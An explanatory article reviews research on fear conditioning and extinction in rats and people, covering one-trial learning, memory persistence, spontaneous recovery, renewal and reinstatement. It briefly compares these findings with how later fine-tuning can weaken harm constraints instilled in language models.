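# Fear memories: fast acquisition, resistant extinction, and what they suggest for lasting harm constraints in AI

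## What are fear learning and extinction, and how are they measured?

In fear learning, or Pavlovian fear conditioning, an animal or a person comes to respond defensively to a harmless signal because the signal has come before something harmful. Extinction is the decline of those responses when the signal is repeated without the harm, and also the name of the procedure that produces the decline. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov wrote about extinction in 1927, and researchers have since studied it in snails, insects, rodents and people. Much of the interest is medical, because exposure therapy uses extinction to treat anxiety disorders. Patients repeatedly encounter what they fear in safety, but some relapse afterwards.

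LeDoux (2014) argued in *Coming to terms with fear* that the brain mechanisms that detect threats and control defensive responses differ from those that produce the conscious feeling of being afraid. Part of the evidence is that, in people, damage to the hippocampus disrupts conscious memory of the conditioning but leaves the conditioned responses intact, while damage to the amygdala does the reverse. "Fear" here therefore refers only to the measured defensive responses, not to what a rat may feel.

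### One rat through the standard experiment

*Fear Extinction in Rodents* (Chang, Knapska and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical three-day procedure. On the first day, an experimenter carries a rat in a white box to a small chamber with a floor of steel rods. The light is on, a fan hums, and a tray of dilute acetic acid under the floor smells of vinegar. These background features are part of the context, which also includes the time and the animal's internal state. After three minutes, a tone sounds for ten seconds, and during its last second a one-milliampere current runs through the floor. The tone is the cue, or conditioned stimulus. The shock is the unconditioned stimulus, an event that is unpleasant without any learning. The rat gets five of these pairings, 70 seconds apart, in a phase called acquisition. It hardly freezes before the first pairing, but its freezing increases steeply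 over the five.

The next day, the experimenter carries the rat in a black box to a different chamber, with dim red light, no fan and a smell of ammonia. Rats often freeze in a place where they were shocked, even before any tone sounds, so the experimenter uses a new place to measure fear of the tone alone. The rat moves about normally until the first tone, then freezes, and this freezing is the measure of what it remembers from the day before. The experimenter plays 30 tones in all, without a shock, and freezing slowly falls to near its starting level. Some laboratories separate the memory test from extinction. In the rat study *Neurotoxic lesions of the anterior claustrum influence cued fear memory in rats*, the animals first heard five tones as a memory test and then 30 more as extinction.

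On the third day, the rat returns to the second chamber and hears the tones again. A control group does the same. These rats had the same five pairings and spent the same time in the second chamber on day two, but heard no tones there. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of extinction from the effect of another day passing. The control rats should freeze strongly, while the rats that went through extinction should freeze a little at first and soon stop.

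Freezing can return the day after extinction, even if it had nearly stopped by the end of the session. In *Delayed Recall of Fear Extinction in Rats With Lesions of Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Lebrón, Milad and Quirk (2004) gave rats seven tone-shock pairings and, an hour later, 15 tones alone. One group of 11 had undergone sham surgery, which leaves the brain undamaged. These rats froze for 52% of the tone at the end of acquisition and 3% at the end of extinction. The next day they froze for 48%, only 24 percentage points less than the 72% for sham-operated rats that had skipped extinction.

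The short interval probably made the result worse. Chang and colleagues warn that extinction begun only 15 minutes after acquisition can leave animals as fearful as controls that had no extinction training, and that waiting a day improves retention. Whatever the interval, an animal whose freezing drops sharply within one session may freeze as much as before in the next, while one whose freezing drops less may keep that reduction. For this reason, Sevenster, Visser and D'Hooge (2018), in *A translational perspective on neural circuits of fear extinction*, treat the decline within a session as a poor marker of lasting change and prefer a later test, usually after 24 hours.

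Researchers have no settled name for that later test. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered 242 human studies and lists "fear recall" and "extinction recall" among the terms in use, often interchangeably. This can happen because the same result can show both. The rats' 48% was below the control group's 72%, which is evidence that they retained some extinction, but it was also a large recovery of fear from their own 3% the day before.

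### The measures

Freezing is the absence of all movement except breathing. Observers can time it from video with a stopwatch, ideally without knowing which group a rat belongs to. Automated systems use a sensor under the chamber. In Chang and colleagues' set-up, the sensor takes five readings a second, and the software counts the rat as freezing when at least five readings in a row fall below a threshold, so a pause shorter than a second does not count. Towards the end of a long session, the software can score a calm, inactive rat as slightly frozen when a person watching would not.

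A second measure uses behaviour that fear interrupts. The experimenter first trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food at a steady rate, then sounds the tone and records how far the pressing slows. Lebrón and colleagues computed

suppression ratio = (P − T) / (P + T),

where P is the rate of pressing in the minute before the tone and T the rate during it. A rat that presses 20 times a minute before the tone and 5 times a minute during it scores 15/25, or 0.6. A score of 1 means that pressing stopped altogether and 0 that the tone made no difference. (Another common version divides T by the sum of the two rates, so that 0 means complete suppression and 0.5 none.) In the sham-operated rats that went through extinction, the ratio was 1.0 at the end of acquisition, 0.2 at the end of extinction and 0.70 the next day. It moved in the same direction as freezing, though the two scales do not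 match: when pressing had stopped completely, the rats were freezing for only about half of the tone. Neither number is a reading of how much fear memory a rat has.

In people, researchers often measure startle. A sudden loud noise makes a person blink, and the blink is stronger if the noise comes during a cue the person has learned to fear. The experiment in *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* recorded the blink with electrodes over the muscle that closes the eyelid. Researchers measure skin conductance even more often. Sweating makes the skin conduct electricity better, and two electrodes on the palm detect the change within seconds. Researchers also ask people how strongly they expect a shock.

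Most human experiments use two cues, one paired with the shock and one that always comes without it. Researchers measure learning as the difference between a person's responses to the two cues, which removes any response the person would have to any picture on a screen. Other unpleasant events can replace the shock. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* lists blasts of air to the throat, loud noises and recordings of a woman screaming.

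It is still partly unclear how well the human measures of fear agree. In *Measuring fear*, Constantinou, Purves and colleagues (2021) showed 73 young adults a small and a large circle, 12 times each, and followed one of them with a shock to the wrist on 9 of its 12 appearances. After a ten-minute break, participants saw each circle 24 times with no shocks. They rated their expectancy from 1 (certain of no shock) to 9 (certain of a shock). The ratings for the two circles differed by 6.59 points late in acquisition, 2.07 early in extinction, and 0.14 late in extinction. The difference in skin conductance also shrank to about zero. Yet when participants then rated how the circles made them feel, they rated the one that had come with shocks 2.99 points worse on a nine-point scale, though the ratings had not differed before the experiment. Expectancy ratings alone would not have revealed this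 remaining dislike. It may have been stronger straight after acquisition and partly faded, but Constantinou and colleagues took no such rating then.

### Responses and memories

A memory is a lasting change in the nervous system, while a response is what the animal does on one occasion. The response depends not only on the memory but also on whether the cue brings it to mind, whether another memory opposes it, and the animal's state at the time. Psychologists call this the difference between learning and performance. If a rat freezes at a tone and rats without the pairings do not, the freezing is good evidence of a memory, but a lack of freezing is much weaker evidence that there is no memory.

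Lebrón and colleagues also tested rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, whose memory of extinction seemed to vanish. These rats extinguished normally on the first day, down to 2.4% freezing, but the next day they froze for 81% of the tone, exactly as much as rats with the same damage that had never had extinction. Both groups then heard two tones a day without shock. The rats with the earlier extinction session lost their fear faster, and from the fourth day they froze less than the comparison group. Some memory of extinction had therefore survived without showing in behaviour on the earlier test. The comparison group had only five rats, but the difference was significant on four successive days.

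The same caution applies when an animal stops showing fear. Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking Extinction*, point out that the animal may have learned that the cue no longer predicts the shock, that the cue predicts it less reliably, or that the cue still predicts it just as well but something else is preventing it for now. Each of these can produce the same fall in fear during extinction, but they lead to different behaviour later. Extinction may also remove one part of what the animal learned, such as the emotional reaction, and leave the rest. An experiment that measures only that part will then make the whole memory appear to have been erased.

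According to *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction*, a memory that is truly forgotten disappears, whereas an extinguished memory is usually thought only to become harder to retrieve. The main tests of extinction therefore check whether the response returns. In renewal, it returns when the animal meets the cue outside the context where extinction took place. In spontaneous recovery, it returns after time has passed. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal has received the shock again without the cue. Researchers often call these three effects, along with unusually rapid relearning, relapse.

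### Four claims in one phrase

Sevenster and colleagues summarize the standard view that animals acquire fear very fast and retain it robustly, while extinction takes extensive training and leaves a fragile memory. "Fast acquisition and resistant extinction" is a fair label for that view, but it combines four claims that each need a separate test.

1. Few trials to learn. The experimenter counts how many pairings it takes before the cue alone produces the response. According to Chang and colleagues, one can be enough.
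2. Long retention. The experimenter leaves the animal alone after acquisition, with no further tones or shocks, and tests it weeks or months later. LeDoux describes conditioned fear as often lasting for life.
3. Slow decline when the danger stops. The experimenter counts how many tones without shock it takes to bring the response down to a set level.
4. Return after the decline. The experimenter tests for renewal, spontaneous recovery or reinstatement.

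Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A memory could last for years undisturbed but give way immediately to contrary experience, and a response could fade slowly but never return. In the sham-operated rats of Lebrón and colleagues, freezing fell quickly, to nearly zero after 15 tones, but most of it was back the next day.

Trial counts can also mislead. Experimenters chose the standard procedure's five pairings and 30 tones presented alone, so the ratio does not show that fear is six times easier to learn than to extinguish. They use five pairings and a fairly strong shock because that combination reliably produces robust fear. A pairing is also a much more forceful event than a tone followed by nothing, so equal numbers of trials do not give the animal equal amounts of evidence. Chang and colleagues call learning from a single exposure a unique feature of fear memory,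 but experiments on fear alone cannot settle whether other kinds of learning share it.

Learning this way plausibly helps an animal survive, because ignoring a real danger signal may kill it, whereas freezing at a false alarm usually loses it only some time. Dunsmoor and colleagues describe persistent fear as a better-safe-than-sorry strategy, in which keeping some trace of the original memory protects against a threat that is now rare but has not gone away.

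### The comparison with AI training

Developers of AI systems have a problem that looks similar. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then shapes its conduct, for instance by rewarding useful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is any further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples, often for a customer's own purpose. These stages generally adjust the same numerical weights, so later training can weaken what the model learned earlier, even when nobody intends it. A developer who wants a model to have a harm constraint, a trained disposition to avoid certain harmful actions even when other goals favour them, will therefore care about its persistence, the share of the trained behaviour that remains after later training towards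 something else. Fear is an obvious place to look for ideas, because a few bad experiences can give an animal a tendency to avoid harm that many safe experiences suppress but do not seem to remove completely. Developers can usually supply plenty of examples, so they need fast learning less than they need a constraint that later training cannot easily weaken.

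## How few bad experiences does a lasting fear need?

One bad experience can be enough to create a fear if the event is strong and the animal has had time to take in what came before it. But the best evidence that fear can last most of a lifetime comes from rats that received many shocks.

### One shock in a new place

In the simplest one-trial experiment, a rat learns to fear the place where it was shocked, with no tone as a cue. Barot, Chung and colleagues (2009), in *Functional Imaging of Stimulus Convergence in Amygdalar Neurons during Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, put rats in an unfamiliar chamber for 30 minutes and gave them a single foot shock after 26. The rats froze for 72% of the remaining four minutes. That might have been a direct reaction to the shock, so the next day's test was more important. The rats spent eight minutes in the chamber without a shock and again froze strongly,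 while control rats that had been there the day before without being shocked did not.

A second group received the shock on entering the chamber and then stayed for the full 30 minutes. These rats hardly froze after the shock (6%) and showed no fear of the chamber the next day. Researchers call this the immediate-shock deficit. The usual explanation is that a rat needs time to form a memory of a place, and an immediate shock comes before the rat has a memory to associate with it. Rats that have explored the chamber on an earlier day learn more from an immediate shock, which fits this explanation.

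Too much familiarity has the opposite effect. A third group in the same experiment already knew the chamber well and received its shock after the usual 26 minutes. These rats froze for 43% of the four minutes after the shock, but a day later they too showed no sign of fear.

A stronger shock can partly make up for bad timing. In a study of 208 rats, Bevins, McPhee and colleagues (1997, *Journal of Experimental Psychology*) found that an immediate two-second shock of one milliampere produced fear of the chamber on all four of their measures. At half that current, the rats showed no fear apart from more defecation in one of two experiments. Rats can also learn to fear being carried to the chamber, which explains some, but not all, of the freezing after an immediate shock.

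Passive avoidance is another one-trial procedure, and it measures what a rat holds back from doing. Rats prefer the dark, and one placed on a brightly lit runway will normally walk into a dark box within seconds. If it receives a shock there, it hesitates the next time. Ader, Weijnen and Moleman (1972), in *Retention of a passive avoidance response*, gave 360 rats one shock each, varying its strength and length. They later put each rat back on the runway and timed how long it took to enter, up to a limit of 300 seconds. These are the median times for the rats tested after 48 hours, with ten rats in each group:

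| Length of shock | 0.125 mA | 0.25 mA | 0.5 mA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 s | 46.5 s | 252.5 s |
| 3 seconds | 6 s | 48 s | 300 s |
| 9 seconds | 41 s | 75 s | 300 s |

Rats that had never been shocked took 5 seconds to enter. Compared with them, rats given the weakest, shortest shock showed no measurable avoidance after two days, while the strongest shock kept most rats out for the full five minutes. A claim that one trial is enough to create a lasting fear therefore means little unless it specifies the strength and duration of the shock.

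The time a rat spends in the apparatus before the shock also matters. In *Influence of contextual exposure on memory strength and precision for inhibitory avoidance* (2025), from LaLumiere's laboratory, rats waited in the lit part for 10 or 60 seconds before a door opened to the dark part, where they received one shock. The rats that waited 60 seconds avoided the dark part for longer, both two days and four weeks later. Of those that waited 10 seconds, most crossed again fairly soon, but a few held off for a long time. Some rats in this group had apparently learned a good deal from the single shock and others very little, which an average would hide.

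Five minutes in the apparatus on the previous day made the later avoidance even stronger. Barot and colleagues' familiar group seemed to show the opposite effect, probably because the amount of exposure differed. A short visit gives the rat a memory of the place that it can later associate with the shock, while long exposure also teaches it that nothing happens there. The short visit has to be to the place where the rat is later shocked. When rats instead spent the five minutes in a similar apparatus where they never received a shock, they later avoided the two apparatuses about equally.

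### One bout of illness

Animals can learn to avoid a food after one bad experience, although Chang and colleagues call learning from a single exposure unique to fear. In the 1950s the psychologist John Garcia gave rats saccharin water while exposing them to radiation that made them ill. After one pairing, they avoided saccharin for more than a month, according to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015). They seldom avoided the compartment where they had received the radiation. In other experiments by Garcia and his colleagues, rats developed an aversion even when the injection that made them ill came 75 minutes after the drink. Later experiments found aversions after delays of several hours. When psychologists had paired lights or tones with shock, they had found little or no learning if the delay was longer than a few seconds.

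The reason might have been that tastes are more noticeable than other cues, or that illness is a more powerful event than shock. Garcia and Koelling tested these explanations in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966). Each time a rat licked a spout, it got saccharin-flavoured water and set off a flashing light and a clicker. Some rats received radiation that made them ill, and others received electric shocks. The researchers then tested the cues separately. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but went on drinking plain water that came with the light and clicks. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite.

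Learning depended on the combination of cue and punishment. The animals learned to associate the light and clicks with shock, so those cues were noticeable and the shock was strong enough. Garcia argued that evolution had favoured linking taste with illness, since poison usually comes in food and takes time to act.

Several journals rejected the paper. In a retrospective, Garcia (1981) says his group then repeated the experiment with food pellets, using size and taste as the two cues. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a certain size, and illness made them avoid a certain taste. Domjan points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls. Later experiments, mainly in his own laboratory, supplied them, and the effect has held up.

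Novelty matters for tastes much as it does for places. In the late 1970s, Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual ice cream just before chemotherapy, which often causes nausea. They later ate less of it than children who had no chemotherapy or whose chemotherapy did not follow the ice cream. Giving children a new food before chemotherapy also reduced the harm to their normal diet, because they tended to connect their nausea with the new food rather than familiar ones.

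Fast learning is therefore not unique to fear. In both cases, though, one trial is enough under fairly narrow conditions: the event is strong, the cue is new or nearly new, and the animal readily connects that kind of cue with that kind of harm. One trial is unlikely to make an animal fear a place or avoid a taste that it has met many times without harm.

### A pairing whose effect appears later

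A single experience can leave no visible fear and still change what an animal learns next. In *Subthreshold Fear Conditioning Produces a Rapidly Developing Neural Mechanism that Primes Subsequent Learning*, Cole, Lee and colleagues (2019) paired a four-second light with a half-second shock of 0.4 milliamperes, which they chose because one such pairing was too weak to produce a lasting fear on its own. Two days after training, the light increased startle at a burst of noise much more in rats that had received two of these pairings an hour apart than in rats that had received one.

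To check whether two shocks simply have more effect than one, Cole and colleagues gave a third group two shocks and two lights, but the first shock came two minutes before the light instead of together with it. These rats showed much less fear than the rats with two true pairings. So the first pairing had left a trace of the connection between light and shock, although a rat tested after that pairing alone would have appeared to learn nothing. In earlier work with the same procedure, the trace still helped when the second pairing came several days later.

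A different bad experience can strengthen the fear learned from a single one. *Facilitation of fear learning by prior and subsequent fear conditioning* (2018) reports that ordinary tone-shock training strengthened what rats learned from a single light-shock pairing an hour or a day later, but not four minutes later. The training also strengthened what rats had learned from a light-shock pairing an hour earlier. Laboratory rats usually arrive with no history of shocks. In an animal with a harder past, apparent one-trial learning may depend partly on earlier bad experiences that nobody saw.

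### How long the fear lasts

Gale, Anagnostaras and colleagues (2004), in *Role of the basolateral amygdala in the storage of fear memories*, gave rats ten pairings of a tone and a shock, waited 16 months, which is most of a laboratory rat's adult life, and then gave the same rats ten pairings with a new tone. Rats with undamaged brains froze as much at the old tone as at the new one. This is remarkable retention, but the test may overstate it slightly, because the rats had received ten fresh shocks beforehand, and new shocks can revive an old fear or make a rat warier of tones in general.

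These rats had ten pairings with the first tone, so the experiment cannot show that a fear learned in one trial lasts as long. Researchers sometimes conflate fast learning with lasting memory. *Persistence of fear memory across time requires the basolateral amygdala complex* (Poulos, Li and colleagues, 2009) begins by describing a defensive system that can learn from a single trial and does not forget over the animal's life. Its experiment does give a reason to think that the two properties are related. Poulos and colleagues destroyed the basolateral amygdala, the part of the amygdala where cue and shock signals meet, and then trained the rats with many more shocks than usual. The rats reached a normal level of fear, so other parts of the brain can evidently learn to fear a place. But the rats learned slowly, and when they were tested again much later, they had forgotten a good deal.

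Fears that really did come from one event have been shown to last for weeks. Garcia's rats avoided saccharin for over a month. In LaLumiere's experiments, rats that had visited the apparatus the day before their single shock still avoided it four weeks later, and for longer than they avoided a similar apparatus where nothing had happened. Their avoidance had weakened since the first test, but when the data from all the experiments were pooled, it weakened only in females. All these animals were adults or nearly so, and age affects how long the fear lasts. In *Developmental and molecular contributions to contextual fear memory emergence in mice*, mice trained at 15 or 20 days old no longer feared the place a week later.

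### How one event can change the brain

*Fear conditioning and the basolateral amygdala* (Sun, Gooch and Sah, 2020) sets out the standard account of how a rat learns to fear a tone paired with a shock. Signals about both reach the same nerve cells in the lateral nucleus, part of the basolateral amygdala. They arrive through synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to another, in this case by releasing the chemical glutamate. At first the tone excites these cells too weakly to make the rat freeze, whereas the shock excites them strongly.

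The receiving side of the synapse carries a protein called the NMDA receptor. It opens only when glutamate has arrived and the cell is already electrically excited. A tone alone supplies the glutamate but not enough excitation. A shock during the tone supplies the excitation, so the receptor opens and calcium flows into the cell. The calcium triggers long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of the tone's synapses. From then on the tone alone can excite the cells, which pass the signal to the central amygdala and on to the regions that produce freezing. This mechanism doesn't require repetition, so a single pairing can produce the fear if the receptors open widely enough.

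Barot and colleagues designed their single-shock experiment to test whether signals meet in this way. They tracked *Arc*, a gene that active nerve cells switch on. Its product stays in the cell's nucleus for about five minutes, and by 25 to 30 minutes it has moved out into the rest of the cell. This is why they left 26 minutes between the chamber and the shock. When they examined the brain at the end of the half hour, product outside the nucleus marked cells that had responded to the new chamber, and product inside it marked cells that had responded to the shock. Cells with product in both places had responded to both.

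In the rats that learned, 3.9% of the basolateral amygdala cells sampled had responded to both the chamber and the shock, compared with 0.6% to 1.3% in the other groups. The total share of active cells was about the same in the rats that learned (18%) as in the controls and the immediate-shock rats (16%), so the overlap distinguished the learners. In the hippocampus, which processes information about places, cells responded to the new chamber but not to the shock. Each group had only four rats, but the differences were large.

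Barot and colleagues then injected rats with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. The rats still reacted vigorously to the shock, but they did not learn, and few of their cells showed both signals. This result fits the account but doesn't prove it, because the drug acted throughout the brain. It also reduced the chamber signal and the shock signal separately, which would lower the overlap in any case.

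A shock excites some cells in the amygdala and also releases noradrenaline and acetylcholine, which change how readily cells across wide areas of the brain respond and adapt. Both chemicals contribute to fear learning and may explain why a strong event teaches more than a weak one. Stress hormones may contribute over a longer period. Monsey, Boyle and colleagues (2014) found that prolonged exposure to one of them, corticosterone, improved the storage of a later fear memory in rats. Some cells in the basolateral amygdala normally inhibit the others. During training, the tone and the shock each quieten a different type of these inhibitory cells, which makes the remaining cells easier to excite.

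Consolidation then turns the fresh memory into a stable one. One-trial learning is convenient for studying this process because the experimenter knows to the second when the learning took place. In *The Effect of ECS on One-Trial Avoidance Learning*, Madsen and McGaugh (1961) gave rats an electroconvulsive shock to the brain straight after a single foot shock, and the rats later avoided the place less. McGaugh (1966) concluded in a review, *Time-dependent processes in memory storage*, that treatments given up to several hours after an event can weaken or strengthen the memory of it. Consolidation during those hours involves making new proteins, and studies collected in *Amygdala's involvement in facilitating associative learning-induced plasticity* show that blocking this in the amygdala after training impairs retention.

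Lasting fear may also depend on a still later stage. According to *A Critical Time Window of Neocortex Modulation for Remote Fear Memory*, it requires activity in the medial prefrontal cortex about 18 hours after training. In people, non-invasive stimulation of that region at that time reduced fear at a late test but not at an early one. A single terrible experience may produce a lasting memory, but the brain may still be processing it most of a day later.

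Oddly, the hidden trace in Cole and colleagues' experiment did not seem to need this period. Switching off much of the basolateral amygdala before the first weak pairing stopped that pairing from helping the second. Switching it off immediately after the first pairing made no difference, and neither did drugs that block two of the chemical pathways involved in consolidation.

### What the account does not explain

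Sun and colleagues regard the evidence for strengthened synapses as compelling, but conclude that nobody has yet explained how pairing a tone with a shock strengthens them. The main difficulty is timing. In the standard procedure, the shock comes in the last second of a ten-second tone. But cells in the lateral nucleus respond to a long tone for at most several hundred milliseconds, and NMDA receptors there close within roughly a tenth of a second. The synapses carrying the tone should therefore have been silent for more than eight seconds when the shock arrives. Animals can even learn when the shock comes a second or two after the tone ends. Some trace of the tone must last until the shock. Noradrenaline and acetylcholine might help, but how they act on the synapses during training is unclear. Some cells also change their response to the tone without appearing to respond to the shock, which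 the standard account does not predict.

It is also uncertain how much of the memory stays in the amygdala. In *Anterior basolateral amygdala neurons comprise a remote fear memory engram*, Hammack, Fischer and colleagues (2023) labelled the cells that were active while mice received five shocks in a chamber. When the mice returned three weeks later, 30% of the labelled cells became active again, compared with 20% in mice that had visited the chamber without shocks. The number of reactivated cells did not predict how much a mouse froze. Hammack and colleagues infer that connection strength matters more than the number of cells, but with only five mice in each group, they could easily have missed a relationship.

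Some of the learned response also survives damage to the region. In *Lateral and Basal Amygdala Account for Opposite Behavioral Responses*, Manassero, Renna and colleagues (2018) describe destroying the lateral nucleus of the amygdala in rats four weeks after training. The rats no longer froze at the threatening cue, but they still moved away from it.

Finally, a cue and a shock can occur together without any learning about the cue. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts a shock, and an experimenter then presents the tone and a light together, followed by the same shock. The rat does not come to fear the light, even though the light coincides perfectly with the shock. Psychologists call this blocking. The usual explanation is that the rat already expects the shock because of the tone, so there is little prediction error, the difference between what the animal expected and what happened.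 A synapse that responded only to coincidence could not detect that difference, so the amygdala must receive some other signal that depends on whether the shock was expected. A rat's first shock, in a place it has just explored, is almost entirely unexpected, so the prediction error is large.

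## How do we know that extinction leaves the fear memory in place?

After extinction, fear of a cue can return even if the cue is never paired with shock again. This is the main argument that the fear memory survives, because the fear could not return this way if extinction had destroyed what the animal learned. The evidence comes from spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement, with some support from rapid relearning. Each effect might also have a simpler explanation, so the argument depends on how well the experiments control for it.

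The opposing view has an exact form in a model that the psychologists Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. For a single cue, one number, V, stands for the strength of the association between cue and shock, and it changes after every trial:

V(new) = V(old) + α × (λ − V(old))

Here λ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it does not, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. The term in brackets is the prediction error. If α is 0.3, five pairings raise V from 0 to about 0.83, and 30 tones without a shock bring it back to almost 0, the value for a rat that has never heard the tone. The model therefore predicts that extinction erases the association. Most researchers now reject that prediction because of relapse, as Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) note in *The computational nature of memory modification*.

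### Spontaneous recovery

Pavlov discovered spontaneous recovery in dogs, measuring saliva instead of fear. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a lecture demonstration with a dog that had learned that the sound of a metronome came before food. Pavlov sounded the metronome for 30 seconds at a time, at two-minute intervals, without giving food, and counted the drops of saliva. In the last of these trials, the dog produced 3 drops, the first after 13 seconds. He continued the lecture and sounded the metronome again 23 minutes later. This time the dog produced 6 drops, the first after 5 seconds.

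Pavlov gave two reasons to doubt that the dog had simply been tired and then rested. First, the salivary glands work harder when food continues to follow the signal, yet they do not tire. Second, he described a dog that had learned to expect acid in its mouth after a touch and a cold stimulus were applied to its skin together. The cold stimulus alone never made this dog salivate. Yet after three applications of cold without acid, the dog no longer salivated to the touch alone, and hardly salivated to the combination. The nerve cells for touch had been idle during those three trials, so they could not have been exhausted.

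Pavlov concluded that extinction inhibits the old reflex and does not destroy it, and a further observation fitted this idea. A dog's extinguished response to the sight of meat powder normally took between half an hour and an hour to recover. When an experimenter put weak acid into the dog's mouth straight after extinction, the response was almost fully back about five minutes later, but this recovery soon wore off. A passing disturbance can plausibly lift an inhibition for a few minutes, but it is hard to see how it could briefly rebuild a destroyed connection.

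Pavlov wrote that well-established reflexes always returned to full strength after extinction, but that reflexes still being formed, which were weak and irregular, sometimes needed fresh pairings to return. His evidence that learning survives extinction therefore applies best to reflexes that were already well established.

Fear recovers in the same way, as it did overnight in the rats of Lebrón and colleagues. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reports that in his laboratory the response on the first test trial can be as strong as it was at the end of acquisition, though on the second trial it usually is not. Fear can also recover after a more active treatment than plain extinction. In one experiment by Bouton and Peck, rats learned that a tone meant shock and then that it meant food, until they no longer feared it. They feared the tone again when they heard it 28 days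 later.

### Renewal

Bouton and King (1983) ran the classic renewal experiment, which Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues describe in *Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*. The experimenters first paired a tone with a shock in one chamber, A, until the tone reliably suppressed the rats' behaviour. They then divided the rats into three groups. One group heard the tone without shock in chamber A, another heard it without shock in a different but equally familiar chamber, B, and the third had no extinction. Finally, all the rats heard the tone in chamber A.

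Fear fell at the same rate in both chambers during extinction. In the final test, the rats that had gone through extinction in chamber A showed very little fear, while those that had gone through it in chamber B were very afraid. On the first trial of that test, the chamber B group was as afraid as the rats that had never had extinction.

Bouton and King found no measurable fear of chamber A at the time of the test, even though the rats had received shocks there. This counts against the possibility that extinction had greatly weakened their fear of the tone and that fear of the chamber made up the difference. If the chamber had been supplying part of the fear, the tone should also have frightened the rats less when they first heard it in B, but it did not. The same result counts against the idea that the rats had learned to fear only the combination of tone and chamber A.

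Chamber B might instead have become a safety signal, so that the rats still feared the tone as much as ever but felt protected in B. To test this, Bouton and King had also taught all the rats to fear a light. After the tone's extinction, they presented the light without shock in B. If B had become a general safety signal for the rats that had gone through extinction there, those rats should have lost their fear of the light faster than the other groups did. Their fear dropped at the same rate, so what they had learned in B was about the tone.

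Researchers name the versions of this experiment with three letters, for the places of acquisition, extinction and test.

| Design | Acquisition | Extinction | Test | Has the cue come with shock in the test place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | A | B | A | Yes |
| ABC | A | B | C | No |
| AAB | A | A | B | No |

Leaving the place of extinction is enough to bring back fear of the tone. In ABC and AAB experiments, the fear returns in a place where the rat has never heard the tone with a shock, and often has never received a shock at all. ABA experiments can't show this on their own, because the rat returns to the place where the tone was dangerous and may have learned only which place is which.

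The ABC design also allows a clean comparison, as in *Fear renewal preferentially activates ventral hippocampal neurons projecting to both amygdala and prefrontal cortex in rats*. All the rats received five tone-shock pairings in A and then 45 tones alone, which ten rats heard in B and another ten in C. Both groups were then tested in C. Since the test chamber and the tone were the same for everyone, a difference in freezing had to come from what the tone meant to the rats in that chamber. In experiments on AAB renewal, the test chamber might simply alarm the animals because it is strange. Researchers can address this by letting the animals get to know the chamber before training, as *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal* did with rats that learned cues for alcohol or sugar.

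Bouton writes that ABC renewal is usually weaker than ABA renewal, and that AAB renewal is the hardest to detect. That ranking does not always appear. *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* compared all three designs in rats that had learned to avoid a shock by crossing a box. The rats crossed more often outside the extinction context (4.3 times on average, compared with 3.2 inside it), and the size of this difference did not depend reliably on the design.

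Renewal also persists after longer extinction training. Bouton and Swartzentruber gave rats eight pairings, then presented the cue alone 84 times. The rats stopped showing fear after about 20 of these presentations, but even after all 84, fear returned in the original context. Other laboratories found renewal after more than 160 presentations, and in one comparison, 100 presentations reduced it no more than 20 did. A massive amount of extinction may weaken renewal, however. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) cites a 2003 paper by Denniston, Chang and Miller that reported this effect.

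### Reinstatement

Rescorla and Heth showed in 1975 that a few shocks on their own can bring back an extinguished fear. Rescorla and Cunningham (1977), in *The erasure of reinstated fear*, repeated the finding with rats that pressed a bar for food. In their second experiment, 24 rats received eight pairings of a two-minute tone with a half-second shock, followed by 16 tones without shock over four days. The rats then received four shocks with no signal and heard the tone again in a later session. The suppression ratio measured their fear, with 0 meaning complete suppression of bar pressing and 0.5 meaning none.

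In the group that received only the tone at the test, the ratio was 0.44 at the end of extinction and 0.18 after the shocks. Fear had clearly returned, though it was already fading by the second tone, when the ratio was 0.34.

One group of rats also knew a light that had never come with a shock, so their response to it shows whether the four shocks had made them wary of any signal. After the shocks, their ratio was 0.43 for the light and 0.16 for the tone. The shocks had therefore brought back fear of the tone, which had once predicted shock, without making the rats afraid of signals in general.

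Rescorla and Cunningham thought that during acquisition a rat learns both that the tone goes with the shock and what the shock is like. On their account, extinction weakens the rat's representation of the shock as well as the association, and a new shock restores that representation. They predicted that any other frightening cue, presented without shock just before the test, would weaken the representation again. As predicted, rats feared the tone less when they first saw a light that they had learned to fear, with a ratio of 0.33 instead of 0.18. A light that had never predicted shock did not have this effect.

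Bouton proposes that the new shocks make the rat expect shock in the chamber where it receives them, and that this expectation brings back its fear of the tone. In his experiments, reinstatement did not occur when rats were shocked in one chamber and tested in another, or when they spent a long time without further shocks in the chamber where they had been shocked before being tested. These findings show that the surroundings matter a great deal, although Rescorla and Cunningham had earlier argued that fear of the surroundings could not adequately explain their own results.

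Westbrook and colleagues (2002), in *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus*, found that fear also returned when rats received the shock in the extinction chamber but were tested somewhere else. The rats may have learned to associate the tone with that chamber during extinction, so when they were later shocked there, the tone came to remind them of a dangerous place.

### Fast and slow relearning

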